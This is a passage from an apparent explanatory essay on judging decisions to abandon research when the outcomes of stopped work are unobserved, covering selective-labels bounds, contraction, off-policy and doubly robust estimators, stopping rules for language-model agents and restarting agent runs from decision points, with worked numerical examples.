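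*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* reports the same result in a simulation of university admissions. Among the 10% of applicants the university admitted, a test with no predictive value had a strong negative correlation with finishing the degree.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

| Assumption about the 60 stopped lines | Successes they would have had | Success rate for all 100 |
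|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 60 | 16% to 76% |
| On average, no better than the continued lines | 0 to 24 | 16% to 40% |
| On average, between a quarter as likely to succeed and equally likely | 6 to 24 | 22% to 40% |
| As likely to succeed as continued lines with similar early results | 10 | 26% |

The second row assumes only that the managers did no worse than chance. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, suggest a similar assumption for bail, since under the law judges should detain only high-risk people. This assumption doesn't narrow the range for the rule that continues 20 more lines, because the stopped lines could have had 24 successes in total, and 20 of those could be the lines the rule picks. To reduce the top of the rule's range from 60% to 40%, the laboratory would have to assume specifically that those 20 lines were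 no better than the continued lines.

The approach in the third row sets limits on how much stopped and continued lines can differ. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach and recommends basing the limits on knowledge of the field. A reader who finds the limits too tight can loosen them and recalculate.

Only the last row gives a single number, and it requires two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call missing at random, is that lines with the same recorded features have the same chance of success, whether or not the managers continued them. The second, called overlap, is that the managers continued at least some lines of every kind.

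### Filling in the missing outcomes

Imputation means replacing each missing outcome with a prediction based on similar cases. The 26% comes from dividing the lines by their early results.

| Early results | Lines | Continued | Succeeded | Stopped | Imputed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Weak | 60 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |

Half of the continued lines with strong results succeeded, so imputation estimates that 5 of the 10 similar stopped lines would have succeeded too. Only one of the ten continued lines with weak results succeeded, so it estimates another 5 successes among the 50 stopped lines with weak results. A 95% confidence interval for one success in ten runs from almost 0% to 45%, so as many as 22 of those 50 lines might have succeeded. If the managers had never continued a line with weak results, there would be no data on which to base the second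 estimate. Weighting estimators, which use the same records in a different way, depend on the same two assumptions.

The larger problem is that the managers must have had some reason to continue 10 of the 60 lines with weak results. They may have known that a faulty instrument had spoiled the results of those 10. If so, the 10 were better prospects than the other 50, and their 10% success rate overestimates how many of the 50 would have succeeded. The data would not show this difference, because the two groups look identical on record.

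But unrecorded reasons can also be bad. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. If managers continue lines because they like the researcher, the fifty stopped lines might have been as good as the ten that continued, or better. So the laboratory can't be sure whether imputation overrates or underrates the stopped lines.

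In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. If every judge would refuse bail to a certain kind of defendant, the method assumes that such a defendant would have reoffended. In research, the method would rule out by assumption the most damaging kind of premature abandonment, in which a whole field wrongly gives up on something. Before October 2026, it would have filled in "failure" as the outcome of searching for faster 3SUM algorithms.

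Another option is to ask experts to guess the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It separates these patients from those with known outcomes and uses the experts' guesses only for the first group. A laboratory could likewise report one score for the lines of research it finished and another for the abandoned lines whose outcomes experts guessed.

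Guesses about research can be poor, though. Kanke cites a study in which expert researchers rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's. When researchers later carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

### Contraction, step by step

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers to avoid guessing the missing outcomes. Suppose a laboratory assigns 200 similar proposals at random, 100 to each of two managers. Manager A continues 80, of which 28 succeed and 52 fail. Manager B continues 50, of which 20 succeed and 30 fail. The laboratory wants to know whether a scoring rule would choose better than Manager B.

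1. The rule ranks A's 80 continued lines from most to least promising, using only what A could have known at the time.
2. The laboratory drops the 30 lowest-ranked lines, leaving 50, the same number that B continued.
3. It counts the failures among those 50. Suppose 25 of the 30 dropped lines had failed, which leaves 27 failures.
4. It compares these 27 failures with B's 30.

The rule results in three fewer failures per 100 proposals. The laboratory already had every outcome it needed, because the rule only removed lines from A's list. Had the rule started from B's list, it would have had to add lines with unknown outcomes to continue more than 50. For the same reason, the laboratory can't use A's records to test a rule that continues 90.

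The comparison is fair only if the managers' proposals are equally good on average, which is why the laboratory assigns them at random. The laboratory must also define success the same way for both managers' lines and follow them for equally long. A line's chance of success must not depend on which manager is in charge. If A is the better supervisor, the laboratory would mistake the effect of A's help for an effect of the rule. Dropping 30 lines also must not change what happens to the other 50. If A's lines shared a fixed budget, cutting 80 lines to 50 would have given each remaining line 60% more money, and some that would otherwise have failed might have succeeded.

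Contraction leaves out the 20 proposals that A stopped, so it tests A and the rule working together. Suppose the rule alone would have included 10 of those 20 among its 50. Only 40 of its choices would then have known outcomes. If 21 of those 40 failed, the rule's total would be between 21 and 31 failures, and it might be worse than B after all.

Suppose B's records show that the rule would also have continued all 20 of B's successful lines. Then at least 20 of its 50 choices from B's proposals would have succeeded, so it would have had at most 30 failures and couldn't have done worse than B. D'Amour explains that combining both decision-makers' outcomes in this way can give a narrower range than contraction, which takes the rule's outcomes only from the most lenient decision-maker.

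### What random assignment adds

B's records alone put the success rate for all 100 proposals between 20% and 70%, while A's put it between 28% and 48%. Because the laboratory assigned the proposals at random, A's narrower range also applies to B's proposals, apart from chance differences.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) shows when the difference between two managers' results can be used to calculate a single success rate for all lines. Roughly, the lines on which the managers disagree must be typical of all lines. In this example they can't be. A continued 30 more lines than B and had 8 more successes, which would give an overall rate of 27%, but A alone had 28 successes in 100 lines, so the rate must be at least 28%. The managers probably agree on the best lines, and the ones they disagree about are worse than average. Chen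 and colleagues consider the assumption too strong and work out bounds for when it fails.

A laboratory can predict the results of some changes to its decisions more precisely than others. If it gives all of B's proposals to A, it can expect about 28 successes per 100. If it tells B to continue 80 lines instead of 50, it could get anywhere from 20 to 48 successes, because nobody knows which extra 30 lines B would choose.

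Kolesár and colleagues found the same contrast among prosecutors in Massachusetts. They could estimate the effect of reassigning cases to the most lenient prosecutors, but estimating the effect of a quota for the others required further assumptions. They suggest assuming a limit on how often decision-makers disagree, and they estimate one from panels of judges in São Paulo who rule on the same cases. A laboratory could estimate its own limit with fairly little effort by occasionally having two managers judge the same proposal independently.

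A laboratory can test whether advice helps its managers by randomising the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes this design for judges who sometimes receive an AI recommendation. Suppose managers with advice continue 45 of 100 lines and 20 succeed, while managers without it continue 40 of 100 and 16 succeed. If $N$ lines in each hundred would have succeeded if continued, managers with advice missed $N-20$ and those without it missed $N-16$. The advice therefore saved four good lines whatever $N$ is, but it also led to one more failed continuation (25 instead of 24). Because $N$ is unknown, the laboratory still doesn't know how many good lines its managers missed in total.

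### When a critic says the manager was wrong

Often a manager's judgment can be compared only with that of a critic who would have decided differently. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an observer can tell which of two people is better informed when one makes the decisions and the other only gives advice. The observer scores each round using the decision, the advice and the result of the decision, and averages the scores over many rounds. Both people are assumed to care only about winning this comparison.

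Suppose a manager decides whether to accept or reject each of several risky projects, and an adviser makes a recommendation on each. Some scoring system can identify which of them is better informed if the adviser goes first or both commit at the same time, but no system can if the adviser sees the decision first. A laboratory that wants to learn from its critics should therefore have them write down their recommendations before the manager decides.

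Tests of which of two people is better informed can make their decisions worse. Babichenko proves that, when both people commit at the same time, no scoring system can always identify the better-informed one and also guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions. Choosing at random would already achieve half. Real managers usually care about whether their projects succeed as well as about their scores, so the damage might be smaller in practice.

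### Accepting more at first

If the laboratory is still making decisions as well as studying old ones, each line it continues adds an outcome that can improve later decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the best policy for this situation. In its model, cases arrive one at a time, all with the same unknown chance of success. Accepting a case earns $1-c$ if it succeeds and loses $c$ if it fails. Rejecting it earns zero and gives no information about the chance of success.

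Let $n$ be the number of outcomes seen so far and $\hat p$ the estimated success rate. The value of the best policy from that point is

$$V(n,\hat p)=\max\{0,\ \hat p-c+\gamma[\hat p\,V_{\text{success}}+(1-\hat p)\,V_{\text{failure}}]\},$$

where $V_{\text{success}}$ and $V_{\text{failure}}$ are the values after one more success or failure, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, discounts the future. The decision-maker should accept while the second expression is above zero. The term $\hat p-c$ is the expected gain from this case, and the rest is the value of what comes later, including the chance to use what the case teaches.

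Wei proves that the best policy is a threshold on $\hat p$ that starts below the break-even point $c$ and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. The decision-maker should therefore accept more at first and then become stricter.

Suppose a laboratory has finished three lines of a new kind, one of which succeeded, and $c$ is 0.4. The estimated success rate is 33%, so continuing another such line loses about 0.07 on average. But if that line succeeds, the estimate rises to 50%, and each later line of the kind gains 0.1 on average. If 20 more are coming, a one-in-three chance of those gains is worth about 0.67, ignoring discounting. This exceeds the expected loss, so the laboratory should continue the line. If instead 100 of 300 lines had succeeded, even 20 more successes in a row would raise the estimate only to 37.5%, still below $c$, so the laboratory should stop.

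A grader who looked at each case alone would see the same 33% estimate and might call continuing a mistake in both. To judge the decision, the grader also needs to know how many outcomes the laboratory had seen and how many similar lines of research it expected.

Under this policy, a decision to stop is permanent, so an unlucky start can rule out a good kind of research, as it could in Zollman's simulations. If the laboratory discounts future results, that risk is sometimes worth taking. If it cares only about its long-run average, Wei shows that it should always keep some chance of continuing another line of that kind, however bad the record. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the result to several kinds of case, each with its own threshold.

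### How research differs from bail

These methods need far more decisions than most laboratories make. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) uses 331,971 Philadelphia bail cases divided among eight magistrates, while Kirgis and colleagues had two research questions. In the contraction example, the difference between 27 and 30 failures could easily be due to chance. The laboratory would need more than 1,000 continued lines from each manager to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

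Laboratories also rarely assign proposals at random. Managers usually take proposals in their own speciality, and researchers often choose their own projects. Even where courts assign cases at random, the other assumptions can fail. The Philadelphia test rejected the assumptions behind comparisons of lenient and strict magistrates for three of the four types of offence.

Research agents make random assignment easier, because an operator can divide proposals at random among copies with different instructions. The operator can also test a new agent on old decisions, whereas a human manager asked to decide last year's case again would remember it. But a newer model may have been trained on results that came out after the original decision, which would make its judgment look better than it is.

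Bail outcomes are known fairly soon, but research can take decades to pay off, so the outcome is also missing for a line that the laboratory continued at first and dropped later. Suppose the managers dropped 10 of the 24 continued lines that didn't succeed before getting a clear answer. The maximum possible number of successes among all 100 lines then rises from 76 to 86.

Earlier, I set the result of stopping to zero. That is reasonable for bail because a detained defendant can't miss court or reoffend while awaiting trial.

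Research decisions have missing outcomes whether a researcher stops or continues, because continuing for a month uses time that could have gone to something else, and nobody sees what that other work would have produced. Even the seemingly simple calculation for a stricter rule, which would have continued only 25 of the 40 lines, leaves out what the researchers would have done instead of the other 15.

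Lines of research also affect one another, whereas the bail methods assume that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on decisions in other cases. Lines of research compete for staff and computers, and a failed line can leave behind tools or notes that help a later one. For example, Akmal's abandoned notes helped two models find a faster 3SUM algorithm.

Finally, whether a line succeeds depends on who continues it. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that a research agent's result reflects both its choices and how well it carried them out, so a failed run doesn't show which choices were wrong. The ResearchGym agent that failed with an idea already known to work is an extreme example. A researcher ordered to continue may also put in less effort than one who believes in the idea. A grader therefore has to specify who would have continued a stopped line, for how long and with what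 budget, before asking whether it would have worked. Stopping could be right for an agent with a 5% chance of success but premature for one with a 50% chance.

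## Estimating how a different stopping rule would have done

If chance played some part in a laboratory's decisions to stop or continue research, its records can help estimate how it would have done with a more patient stopping rule. When managers continue one of two similar lines of research and stop the other, the result of the line they continued is evidence about the line they stopped.

Off-policy evaluation uses decisions recorded under one rule, the logging policy, to estimate how another rule, the target policy, would perform. Online shops use it to avoid trying bad rules on customers. Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Decision Making Algorithms*, published over 26 million records from a Japanese fashion site that switched at random between two ways of recommending clothes. In one campaign, customers clicked on 0.35% of the items recommended at random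 and 0.50% of those chosen by a learning algorithm. Anyone can therefore estimate the algorithm's click rate from the random method's records and check the estimate against the real figure, but a laboratory has no real figure for the rule it wants to assess.

### Three estimators

Let $X_i$ be what the laboratory knew about line $i$ at the decision point, $A_i$ the action it took, and $Y_i$ the result. Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the probability of action $a$ in situation $x$ under the logging policy, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ the probability under the target policy.

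One approach is to fit an outcome model, $\hat\mu(x,a)$, which predicts the result of each action from the recorded cases. The estimate is the average prediction for the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat\mu(X_i,a).$$

Filling in the missing outcomes of stopped lines is a simple version of this. If the model is wrong, the estimate will be too, and Saito and colleagues point out that the size of the error is hard to determine from the data.

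Inverse-probability weighting needs no outcome model. It multiplies each recorded result by a weight, which is the target policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the logging policy's:

$$\hat V_{\text{weight}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i.$$

If the logging policy rarely continued a certain kind of research line, each one it did continue represents many that it stopped, so its result gets more weight in the estimate.

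The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts from the model's predictions, then uses the weights to correct them for the errors the model made where the outcome is known:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat\mu(X_i,a)+\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\bigr)\right].$$

### One hundred similar decisions

Suppose a laboratory faced 100 similar decision points, and its logging policy continued with probability 0.2 at each. It continued 20 lines, and 5 succeeded. The target policy always continues, so each continued line gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 5 successes count as 25 out of 100, which gives an estimated success rate of about 25% for always continuing.

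This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 20 outcomes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. If the laboratory had continued all 100 lines and 25 had succeeded, the interval would have run from 17% to 35%.

Chance also affects how many lines the laboratory continues. Suppose it had continued 25 lines, again with 5 successes. Plain weighting would still give 25%, although only 20% of the continued lines succeeded. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights (here 125) instead of the total number of lines, which gives 20%.

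The next table shows how the doubly robust estimator copes with mistakes, supposing that 25% is the right answer and 5 the right weight.

| Success rate the model predicts | Weight used | Model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (wrong) | 5 | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 25% | 10 (wrong) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% (wrong) | 10 (wrong) | 40% | 50% | 10% |

A model that predicts a 40% success rate expects 8 successes among the 20 continued lines, but only 5 succeeded. Each of the 3 missing successes is counted five times, so the estimator subtracts 15 percentage points from the model's prediction, which leaves 25%. If the model is right and the weight is wrong, the model's errors on the 20 lines add up to zero, so the weight doesn't affect the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimator adjusts an inaccurate prediction by the wrong amount.

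Even with the right weights, a bad model can make the estimate less precise. If the model predicted 80%, the doubly robust estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be about 15 percentage points, compared with 11 for weighting alone.

Like imputation, all three estimators can be biased by unrecorded reasons for the decisions. Managers also don't usually decide at random, so the laboratory has to estimate the 0.2 from how often they continued similar lines. With a research agent, the operator can present the same decision point many times and count how often the agent continues.

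### Several decisions in a row

A line of research that runs for months passes many decision points, and its weight is the product of the weights at each one. If the logging policy continued with probability 0.8 each time, a line continued six times gets a weight of $1/0.8^6$, or about 3.8. If the probability was 0.5, the weight is $1/0.5^6$, or 64.

With a weight of 64, the estimate is almost useless. Out of 100 lines, only one or two would continue past all six decisions. If two did, the estimated success rate for always continuing would be 0%, 64% or 128%, depending on whether neither, one or both succeeded. Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents impossible answers like 128%, but the estimate would still be based on only two lines.

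The problem is worse when the target policy is a different agent, because every action then affects the weight. If the target policy is the same agent with a new stopping rule, only the decisions to stop or continue affect it, because the probabilities of the agent's other choices are the same under both policies and cancel out. If a new agent were 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, the weight would be $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, consider weighting impractical for long agent runs for this reason. They add that the old probabilities are often unknown, because the records can come from a mixture of models and prompts.

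Some analysts cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. If every success should count 64 times and the cap is 50, plain weighting will underestimate the success rate by 22% on average. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a cap of 50, evaluates each turn of the conversation separately, and makes no claim about a policy's long-run value. A laboratory can't avoid the problem by evaluating each decision separately, because it wants to know what happens if it keeps going. It can, however, weight each month's costs using only the decisions up to that month, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes, so its estimate of costs will be better than its estimate of successes.

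### Effective sample size and overlap

The effective sample size indicates how many equally weighted cases would give about the same precision. For weights $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 20 continued lines that each have a weight of 5, the effective sample size is 20, which is why the confidence interval was so wide. Unequal weights reduce it below the number of observed outcomes. The laboratory in the earlier example continued 30 of its 40 lines with strong early results, of which 15 succeeded, and 10 of its 60 lines with weak results, of which 1 succeeded. Each continued strong line gets a weight of 40/30, and each continued weak line gets a weight of 60/10. The estimated success rate for all 100 lines is 26%, the same as when we filled in the missing outcomes. The effective sample size is only 24, although the laboratory saw 40 outcomes.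 The one success among the weak lines contributes 6 of the 26 percentage points.

Now suppose the managers had always stopped lines with weak results. Overlap would then fail, because the target policy would continue lines with weak results and the logging policy never did. The remaining 30 outcomes would all have the same weight, so the effective sample size would rise from 24 to 30, even though the records would contain no information about 60 of the lines. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) likewise warns that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the records cover the cases that matter to the target policy.

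Plain weighting gives 20%, because it counts the 60 weak lines as failures. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 50%, because that treats the weak lines as if they would succeed at the same rate as the strong ones. The real rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A fitted model would also produce an estimate by extrapolating from the strong lines, but the doubly robust estimator couldn't correct its errors without outcomes from weak lines to compare with the predictions.

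The same thing happens when a researcher always stops after the fourth failure. However many projects they record, they will never learn how often a fifth attempt works. To find out, they would have to continue past the fourth failure now and then, preferably at random.

### Stopping now or next month

To choose the best stopping rule, a laboratory has to evaluate many of them. Plain weighting wastes data here because it uses only lines of research whose recorded decisions exactly match the rule being evaluated. For a rule that stops in month four, it discards a line that the managers stopped in month five, even though that line shows what one extra month produced.

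Nie, Brunskill and Wager (2019), in *Learning When-to-Treat Policies*, developed a method that can use such lines. They wrote it mainly for doctors who must choose when to start a treatment, but it also covers choosing when to stop. It compares stopping now with stopping one period later. Let $\mu_{\text{now}}(t)$ be the expected result of stopping at time $t$, given the history so far, and $\mu_{\text{next}}(t)$ the expected result of stopping at time $t+1$. If a rule stops at time $\tau$, its advantage over never stopping is

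$$V_\pi-V_{\text{never}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{never}}\left[\sum_{t\ge\tau}\bigl(\mu_{\text{now}}(t)-\mu_{\text{next}}(t)\bigr)\right],$$

where the average is over the histories that would arise if nobody ever stopped.

The formula works because the monthly differences add up. For example, the advantage of stopping in month two over never stopping is the advantage of stopping in month two over stopping in month three, plus that of stopping in month three over stopping in month four, and so on to the end. These differences don't depend on the rule, so the laboratory can estimate them once and add up different ones for each rule.

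In the original detector example, a fifth month of work returns the equivalent of 0.90 months on average, so stopping before it saves 0.10 months. About 82% of projects get that far without succeeding, so the average saving is 0.09 months per project. A sixth month returns only 0.74, and 80% of projects reach it, so stopping before it saves another 0.21 per project. A rule that stops after four failures is therefore about 0.3 months of work per project better than one that stops after six.

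Nie and colleagues estimate each difference with its own doubly robust correction. In their simulations, this gave more accurate values than plain weighting and led to better rules. The ordinary doubly robust estimator was slightly more accurate for evaluating a single rule chosen in advance, so their method is mainly useful for comparing many rules.

The method still uses weights to account for lines that stopped earlier, and it has no second safeguard if those weights are wrong. The weights will be much more reliable if a laboratory records its probabilities of continuing than if it has to guess them later. The method also needs overlap and a record of everything that influenced the decisions. It assumes that stopping is permanent, so it can't handle a researcher who pauses work on the internals and reopens it when the crude check fails too.

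### Simulating laboratories that never explore

When there are too many possible decisions to weight, researchers can model the whole process and simulate a different rule. *Exploit or Explore?* does this for the four largest laboratories in a $1.3 billion US programme that determined protein structures between 2000 and 2015. Each project targeted one protein, and the laboratories could make repeated trials. Across the programme, about 98% of trials failed, and 71% of projects got only one trial.

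The study assumes that a laboratory gave each possible trial a score and ran those with the highest scores. The score is the expected payoff plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta_1}{j}}+\theta_2 d,$$

where $j$ is the number of the trial on that protein and $d$ is the time since the previous one. The square root is a bonus for exploring, which is largest for a protein's first trial. The estimated $\theta_2$ is negative, so a project becomes less attractive the longer it has been idle. The expected payoff depends on a machine-learning model's forecast of success, which the study updates as results come in, much as the laboratories did.

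After choosing the values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that best fit the laboratories' real choices, the study simulated their work from 2005 onwards. The simulated output was within 10% of the real output for every laboratory. When the study set both parameters to zero, the simulated laboratories attempted 82% fewer projects, published 51% fewer distinct structures and received 57% fewer citations. They did well in the first year, but then ran out of promising projects because they had not looked for new ones.

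No laboratory worked this way, so the 51% depends on the model. A second fitted model determines whether each simulated trial succeeds. Most proteins had only one real trial, so when a simulated laboratory tries one of them again, the result comes entirely from that second model. The close match with the real output shows that the simulation works for decisions like those the laboratories made, but it is weaker evidence about decisions they avoided.

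The study limits the simulation to proteins that the laboratories attempted, because its forecasts for the others could be poor. This limit matters less for simulating less exploration than for simulating more, because more exploration would require outcomes for proteins that nobody tried. The study also assumes that a trial ended only when it failed, so it can't evaluate a rule for cancelling trials that are under way. Setting both parameters to zero removed the penalty on idle projects as well as the exploration bonus, so the 51% isn't the effect of the bonus alone.

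Liu and colleagues apply the model-based approach to language-model agents. They train a model on recorded runs to predict what the agent will see after each action, then let a new agent act in this simulated world. They report that the simulation ranked agents accurately on several kinds of task, though errors can build up from step to step. For research, such a model would have to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, and if it could do that reliably, the laboratory would have little need to run them.

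### Stopping rules for language-model agents

Evaluating a rule that only stops earlier is much easier, because a complete run already contains the result of stopping at each point. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, used this to study about 6,000 runs in which coding agents fixed software faults. They recovered the agent's code after each command, checked it with hidden tests and added up the cost so far. This let them work out what any such rule would have submitted and spent, without weights or new runs.

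Applying a stopping rule to recorded runs gives an exact result only if the record preserves everything the rule and the evaluator use, and the rule relies at each point only on what the agent had seen by then. The rule also mustn't change the agent's behaviour before it stops. A prompt that tells the agent to finish sooner would change it, so testing that prompt requires new runs. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) checked the approach on models that process a question in repeated loops. It tested three rules on 600 questions, and in all 1,800 cases, actually stopping the model early gave the same stopping point and answer as applying the rule to the recorded run.

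Comparing two rules on the same runs also removes much of the noise. Yang and colleagues calculate that detecting a change of 2 percentage points in the success rate takes 56 tasks this way, compared with about 1,200 if each rule gets its own runs. One of their rules stops once the same code has passed the agent's own tests twice. On 386 new runs, it cut the cost by 23% and lowered the success rate by 1 point, though they couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

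They also split the change in the success rate into three factors:

$$\Delta Q=-r\,u\,\delta.$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code, and $\delta$ is how often those changes fix the code minus how often they break it. If a rule stops half of all runs, the agent would have changed its code in 40% of those, and the changes fix the code 10 percentage points more often than they break it, the rule lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points. This helps explain why the same rule can be safe for one agent and harmful for another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke the code more often than they fixed it, so stopping early improved its results.

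A rule can also stop with some probability at each checkpoint. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates the expected result of such a rule exactly from one complete run. Suppose the agent's answer is wrong at the first checkpoint and right at the second and third. A rule that has a 0.5 chance of stopping at each of the first two checkpoints it reaches, and always stops at the third, stops at the three checkpoints with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its probability of being right is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

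These rules mostly concern when to submit an answer, but others abandon runs that look hopeless. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a rule that stops when the model predicts that it can't succeed. Depending on the model, the rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (units of text) spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a success is worth. A rule that saves an average of 0.3 of a run but loses 4 successes in every 100 runs is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than 7.5 runs. In the detector example, a success was worth 30 attempts, so such a rule would not be worthwhile there.

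*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that stops a run when the model's internal activity predicts failure. The operator chooses what share of eventually successful runs must survive, such as 90%. To be 95% confident that a rule meets that target, the operator would need to test it on at least 29 successful runs that were left to finish, even if the rule would have stopped none of them. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym succeeded in 1 run out of 15. At that rate, the operator would need about 435 complete runs to get 29 successes.

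None of this helps evaluate a rule that continues longer than the recorded agent did, and a laboratory's own records have the same limit. We can't tell from the drift agent's log what the agent would have gained by working on its six approaches for thirty hours instead of fourteen.

### A rule's average and the verdict on one decision

All these methods estimate how a rule does on average. A manager may instead want to know whether a particular line that the laboratory stopped last March would have succeeded. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) draws the same distinction in medicine, between asking whether new patients will do better on a different drug and asking whether a patient who died would have survived on it. The second question requires stronger assumptions, because the answer depends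 on that patient's unobserved circumstances.

Even a perfect experiment may not show whether a team that failed with one approach would have succeeded with another. Suppose a laboratory gives each of many detection problems to one team and picks the team's approach at random. Reading the internals succeeds half the time, and so does improving the crude check. At least two situations could produce these results. Half the problems might be solvable by either approach and the rest by neither, in which case a team that failed with the crude check would also have failed with the internals. Or each problem might be solvable by exactly one approach, in which case that team would have succeeded with the internals.

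An experiment can also answer some questions about groups of past cases. The laboratory that continued 40 of 100 lines had 16 successes. Suppose a separate experiment on similar lines shows that 30% succeed when researchers continue all of them. About 30 of the laboratory's 100 lines would then have succeeded if it had continued them all, including about 14 (23%) of the 60 it stopped. The laboratory can conclude that it probably lost about 14 successes, but it can't tell which lines they were.

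A reviewer can criticise a decision to abandon a line of research if continuing looked worthwhile at the time, which requires only an estimate of the line's chances. To say that abandoning the line prevented a success, the reviewer would need to know how it would have turned out. If an AI agent did the research, its operator can sometimes restart the recorded run from the decision point and have the agent continue the line. But the agent may make different random choices each time, so one successful restart shows only that the line could have worked.

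## Finding out what abandoned work would have produced

To learn what abandoned work would have produced, a laboratory can continue some of the lines it meant to drop, or look for cases in which somebody else continued similar work. An operator can sometimes restart an AI agent from an earlier decision point, which isn't possible with human researchers. All these methods replace a guess with an observed outcome. They differ in who does the extra work and how much effort goes into it. The amount of effort matters because an idea that fails after one month may succeed after ten.

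| Method | Who continues | Budget | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forked continuation | The same agent, restarted | Whatever the operator allows | Runs that the operator can't restore |
| Randomised continuation | The laboratory's own staff or agents | Fixed in advance | Rare successes and slow ones |
| Complete records | The original run, which nobody stopped | The full planned length | Rules that would have gone on for longer |
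| Funding cutoffs | Similar projects that narrowly won a grant | A full grant | Projects far below the cutoff |
| Rivals | A competitor who liked the idea | The competitor's own | Ideas that no competitor wanted |

### Restarting a run from the decision point

Forked continuation means restarting a recorded run from a decision point and taking the action that the agent didn't take. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* with agents that fix software bugs. They call an environment forkable if a fixed sequence of actions has the same probability of producing each result in a restored copy as in the original. For a coding agent, the operator has to restore the files, the conversation so far and everything the agent's tools have returned.

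In each recorded run, they picked up to four steps at which the model had been unsure what to do, favouring steps that changed something, such as edits to a file. They restored each step, had the model choose a different action and let it work to the end. Hidden tests gave each run a result $R$ of 1 if the code worked and 0 if it didn't. The estimated advantage of the original action is

$$\hat A=R_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{fork}}.$$

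A single fork is weak evidence about a single decision, because the model makes new random choices after the restart. Suppose the original action leads to success 40% of the time and the alternative 30% of the time. If each is run once, only the better action succeeds 28% of the time, only the worse one succeeds 18% of the time, and both have the same result 54% of the time. An operator would need about 350 runs of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In training, much of this noise averages out over thousands of decisions. Models trained with forks solved 41.7% of the problems on a standard coding benchmark, compared with 36.7% for models trained for the same time without them.

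Forking is worthwhile only if it is reliable and takes little compute. The forks used 133 of the 321 GPU-hours of training. In a smaller experiment, the benefit disappeared when saving, restoring and replaying a run took four times as much compute. The team also kept only training tasks that behaved consistently across three runs, and many research projects would not pass that test.

The number of restarts also affects the conclusion. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarts models just before their reasoning goes wrong, and counts a failure as recoverable if at least one new attempt reaches the right answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the failure would count as recoverable 57% of the time with eight attempts and 97% of the time with 32. The share of attempts that succeed is more useful, because an operator can compare it with the cost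 of an attempt.

A fork also has to run for long enough. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) compared keeping a model's current commitment with replacing it, starting from the same state each time. Keeping it did better in 90% of 384 cases, but the comparison followed each branch for only two steps and used a stand-in for the final result. A new plan often makes results worse before it improves them, so short forks could make persistence look better than it is.

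If an operator had saved a copy of the agent that rejected six approaches to the drift detector in fourteen hours, they could restart it 20 times from that point and tell it to keep looking. If 3 of the 20 restarts produced a working detector, the estimated chance of success would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 38%. With the original allowance of $3,000 each, the restarts could cost $60,000 in model calls alone, and somebody would have to grade 20 papers. The agent's history would also still contain its arguments that no approach could work, which might lead it to give up again. If the operator deleted those arguments, the restarts would measure the chance of success for a fresh attempt instead of a continuation.

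### Agents that kept using a broken search tool

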